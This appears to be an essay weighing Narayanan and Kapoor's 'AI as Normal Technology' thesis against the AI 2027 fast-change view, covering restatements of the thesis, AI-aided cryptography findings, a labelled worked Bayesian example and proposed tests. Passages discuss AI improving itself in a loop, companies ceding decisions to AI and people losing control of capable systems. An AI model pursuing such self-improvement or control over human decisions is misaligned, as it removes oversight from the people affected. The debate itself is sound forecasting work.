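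Narayanan's answer is also hard to reconcile with his earlier prediction in the conversation that AI's effects on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies". If that were true, deference to AI inside the companies could not change his mind about how suddenly the effects might arrive, as Cotra had asked. The more reasonable reading is that he thinks the gap between laboratories and the wider world is very robust but would reconsider if companies came to rely on AI for almost everything. On that reading, the thesis is more open to refutation than his stronger wording suggests.

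Cotra gave a reason to expect AI to pass several of the tests at around the same time. She thought that most of AI's unreliability might come from one or two missing abilities, above all noticing its own errors and learning from little data. If developers brought these up to human level, they might not have to remove rare errors one application at a time. Narayanan still thought a slow process most likely, but he agreed that it was "not logically required". AI could therefore seem far from passing the shopping agent, personal assistant and phrasebook tests until shortly before it passed all three. This makes the unmet tests less reassuring than they would be if each depended on a separate breakthrough.

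### Attack and defence

The test about cyberattacks concerns policy more than the speed of diffusion. Cotra asked whether there was any level of AI capability that humanity should spend years preparing for before reaching it. Narayanan said he would be convinced that such a level existed if attackers gained on defenders as AI improved, but that he saw no evidence of this in any field.

Narayanan wanted researchers to keep measuring the balance. He cited as a model the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which automated systems attacked and defended one another. Defences had to work within seconds, and each system had to protect something complex throughout the contest. The competition ended in 2016, and as far as he knew, nobody had repeated it.

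Narayanan made a similar concession about biology when Cotra described a hypothetical trial in which AI talked random high school students through making smallpox. He preferred controlling the materials to controlling the models, but he "could see some version of a pause being warranted" if the evidence was compelling and freely available models were too weak to give attackers the same help.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum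 standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The British agency saw no immediate threat either. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...*, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance uses.

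In some ways this is how Narayanan and Kapoor hope such discoveries will go. Companies that wanted to protect the internet found the weaknesses and warned a government, and replacement standards already exist. But an attacker needs only one working method, while defenders have to replace algorithms in software and devices all over the world, many of them owned by hospitals and power companies that upgrade slowly. Here slow adoption keeps people exposed instead of protecting them. If the weaknesses affect encryption, attackers might also be able to read messages they have already intercepted and stored, however quickly the owners upgrade.

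The companies' secrecy is in one sense ordinary practice, since security researchers usually keep a flaw private until others can fix it. Secrecy helps only while nobody else finds the same weaknesses, and two laboratories have already found weaknesses separately. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that restricting AI's ability to find flaws would be counterproductive unless the balance between attack and defence changed. It is too early to know whether that balance has changed, because outsiders can't tell how serious the weaknesses are or how fast networks will switch. If criminals or hostile states broke into many networks before the switch, attackers would have gained in the way Narayanan described.

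### How the thesis changed in restatement

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis as AI improved, and the versions differ in what could refute them.

- April 2025. They made predictions meant to show "whether or not AI is behaving like normal technology", and they expected the large effects to take decades. A failed prediction or a sudden economic transformation would count against them.
- September 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the core was a causal framework, "not any of the specific impacts that it might or might not have". They called this a very weak claim and left the condition about self-improvement to a footnote.
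- 12 November 2025. In the joint statement, which Asterisk published, they accepted that their view would have failed, or would no longer be useful, if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade.
- July 2026. Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, for example through self-improvement.

The September version concedes the most. Its short statement of the core thesis is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that they can shape the result at that point. It includes no timescale, so someone who expects AI to transform the economy in three years could accept all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who shares this causal understanding subscribes to their thesis, which makes it hard to name many opponents.

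In the November version, by contrast, they named for the first time an outcome that would show they had been wrong if it happened within a stated period. The period is long, but a forecast about decades can hardly be tested over a much shorter one.

The best defence of the restatements is that their main idea predates most of the results that might have embarrassed the authors. The essay already described the speed of progress in AI methods as not directly relevant to AI's effects, and Kapoor and Narayanan repeated the point two weeks later in *AGI is not a milestone*. So they did not invent the distinction between capability and impact to explain away the proofs and coding agents of 2026. They also gave their critics new material in the footnote of September 2025 and the failure condition of that November, which they would have had little reason to do if they were trying to escape refutation.

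### The charge that nothing could refute it

The restatements narrow what can count against the thesis. In April 2025, a wrong prediction about forecasting or adoption would have been evidence that AI was not behaving normally. If the core of the thesis is only a causal framework, the same mistake is an error about a detail. The words "unless and until" narrow it further because they exclude the case that matters most to the AI 2027 authors, who also expect AI to be fairly normal until it can automate AI research.

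In its reply to the original essay, the AI Futures Project called this disagreement "paradigmatic". Its writers expected AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, which would make any calculation about what AI can't do irrelevant. From their point of view, a framework that holds only until then leaves out the period that matters most.

Another critic, oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the essay remains popular mainly because people, herself included, would like it to be true. She allows that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but says that this is not the question. She objects partly to what the thesis leaves out. If the main danger is that people lose control of a very capable system, ten years of stable employment would be poor evidence of safety.

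The failure condition in the joint statement has a related weakness in that it comes too late to be much use. By the time companies have deployed strong AGI, nobody will need a test to tell the two views apart, and if the AI 2027 authors are right, it may be too late to act. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat AGI as a property of a system together with its environment. An AI that could do everything in a laboratory but had changed little outside it might not count as AGI, so they could say the condition had not yet applied.

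"AI as Normal Technology" also uses the word "normal" broadly. Thompson, who admires the essay, lists what it treats as normal for a new technology: financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, early chaos over safety, and an arms race between attackers and defenders. Thompson's point is that all of these have happened before. But if AI causes a crash, puts millions out of work and sets off a wave of cyberattacks, each event will have a precedent, so a critic could ask what an abnormal technology would look like before it was out of control.

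Narayanan's assumption about warning signs is also hard to disprove. He told Cotra that he expected a clear warning before any catastrophe, and that if none came, the most likely reason would be that people had not measured the right things. That may be true, but it means that a disaster without warning would not count against his view, because it could be blamed on poor measurement.

He made a similar complaint about people who want governments to intervene. If they can't name something in the real world that would change gradually as the danger grew, he said, their argument has the same structure as a warning that "aliens might land here tomorrow without warning". Cotra answered with her test of deference inside companies, which he accepted as fair. AI 2027 has a version of the same problem, because its authors can move their dates whenever a year passes without strong AGI. They do at least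 publish probabilities, so others can see how much they have changed their minds.

I think the charge of unfalsifiability fits the September version but not the whole body of work. The weak causal claim is close to unfalsifiable, but Narayanan and Kapoor have also made forecasts that could fail, such as decades of gradual economic change. They have not said how many of those forecasts would have to fail before they gave up the framework. In September 2025 they wrote that if they were wrong, they would more likely be "wrong wholesale" than slightly wrong. This suggests that the failures should come together and be easy to recognise, but it could also tempt them to dismiss each early failure as a detail.

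### Measurement as a reply

Narayanan and Kapoor propose more measurement. They argue that much of the effort that goes into prediction is wasted because people can't even agree on how fast AI is spreading now. They described their planned early-warning system for agents as a way to understand the present rather than to predict. They think crossing the thresholds it would detect is necessary for large effects but not always sufficient.

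This is consistent with their claim that no laboratory milestone brings sudden effects. An agent might have to cross a threshold before it could transform accounting, and accountants might still take 15 years to change how they work. But once an agent crossed that threshold, observers could measure how long the change took. If accounting changed within two years, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to explain why the barriers had been so weak.

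Their studies of agents' reliability and of open-ended research are part of the same effort. Kapoor and colleagues say STABL will add evidence on self-improvement, diffusion and bottlenecks.

These projects answer the charge that Narayanan and Kapoor avoid evidence, but only partly answer the charge that their thesis is unfalsifiable. Most of them measure what AI systems can do, while the thesis is mainly about what happens once those capabilities exist. And a measurement tests a thesis only if its proponents have said which result would change their minds. In the joint statement, both groups promised something closer to this. They said they were working together on metrics that could distinguish their two futures in advance, and told Asterisk's readers to expect more.

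### A worked example with invented numbers

Probability theory shows why so much of the evidence has left both sides where they were. Call the two views N, for normal technology, and F, for the fast change that the AI 2027 authors expect. When new evidence E arrives, Bayes' rule gives

odds of N against F afterwards = odds beforehand × P(E if N is right) / P(E if F is right)

Evidence changes the odds between two views only if it is more likely under one than under the other. The numbers in this table are invented, and neither group has endorsed them. They apply to a reader who starts by giving each view a 50 percent chance and considers each piece of evidence separately.

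| Evidence | Chance if N is right | Chance if F is right | Reader's belief in N afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches experts on the leading benchmarks of 2025 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| AI still botches simple flight bookings in 2029 | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| By the end of 2028, an AI company lets AI lead teams and spend large sums | 5% | 50% | 9% |
| By the end of 2028, no AI company does so | 95% | 50% | 66% |

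Both groups expected the benchmark scores, so neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor their critics can cite them as evidence, however impressive they are. A reader who gave the thesis a 50 percent chance before seeing the scores should still do so. Failed flight bookings would change that estimate only a little, because neither group would be very surprised by them. Deference inside an AI company would count heavily against the thesis, and its absence would support the thesis by a smaller but useful amount.

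The example holds only if N predicted the benchmark gains rather than merely allowed for them. If N had given rapid gains a 50 percent chance and F had given them 90 percent, the gains would lower the reader's belief in N from 50 to 36 percent, even though N didn't rule them out. A view that is compatible with every outcome has to divide its probability among them, so it becomes less credible relative to a rival that gave the actual outcome a higher probability.

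In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expected capabilities to keep increasing but also wondered whether AI research was in a rut. In November 2025, they said they expected AI to match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Capability gains before November may therefore count slightly against them, while later gains are close to neutral.

The same rule applies to the failed prediction that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029. Both groups made this prediction. Its failure would favour neither F nor N if they had been equally confident, but the AI 2027 authors wrote that they agreed with this picture of early 2029 "only barely". If such a discovery had a 15 percent chance under F and a 5 percent chance under N, the mathematical proofs of 2026 would favour F by three to one. These numbers are also invented, and the proofs are evidence about capability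 rather than about how fast the world changes. The proofs would favour F less if N's supporters had no particular view on capability.

### Where the two views predict different things

The most useful evidence would be how quickly the outside world changes after AI companies speed up. The AI 2027 forecasters estimate that AI already makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If that figure rose to five and stayed there for two years while jobs, output and medicine changed at roughly their present pace, Narayanan's prediction would have passed a hard test. If large changes instead reached ordinary industries within those two years, neither the essay nor its restatements would explain them well.

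Another good test is how much real-world experience AI needs, because the speed limit depends on it. A reader commenting on the joint statement asked whether AI will be able to handle complex travel bookings after seeing 10 examples instead of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need long experience in each kind of organisation. The AI 2027 authors expect AI research to produce systems that learn as fast as people. Researchers could test this by giving an agent procedures that a company has just invented, which no model could have seen in training, and comparing its progress with that of new employees.

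STABL's founders claim that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than capabilities will. Researchers could try to test this by giving the same model to many firms and measuring how much results vary with how the firms organise their work, then giving similar firms better models and measuring how much results improve. The claim would be supported if organisation mattered more, but large gains from each new model even in badly organised firms would count against it.

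A test of automation needs a fixed list of tasks. Cotra mentioned tracking the share of real problems on GitHub that are solved by AI rather than people. But once AI can solve one type of problem, people will use it for all problems of that type, and only the ones it can't solve will remain. The share could therefore stay low while AI improved enormously. Thompson quotes a better measure from the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI could not yet do any 2022 job from start to finish, not even translation or customer support. Because the list of jobs stays the same, AI's progress through it would be visible, and AI 2027 predicts much faster progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

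Competition between companies offers one more test. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in the original essay that market forces would keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business. Cotra feared that chief executives would have to follow AI's decisions because every competitor did. Researchers could compare companies that let AI make important decisions with similar companies that keep people in charge. If the companies relying on AI kept failing or reversing course, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If they kept winning customers, the pressure to give up control would grow, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have to rely on laws, rather than the market, to keep people in control.
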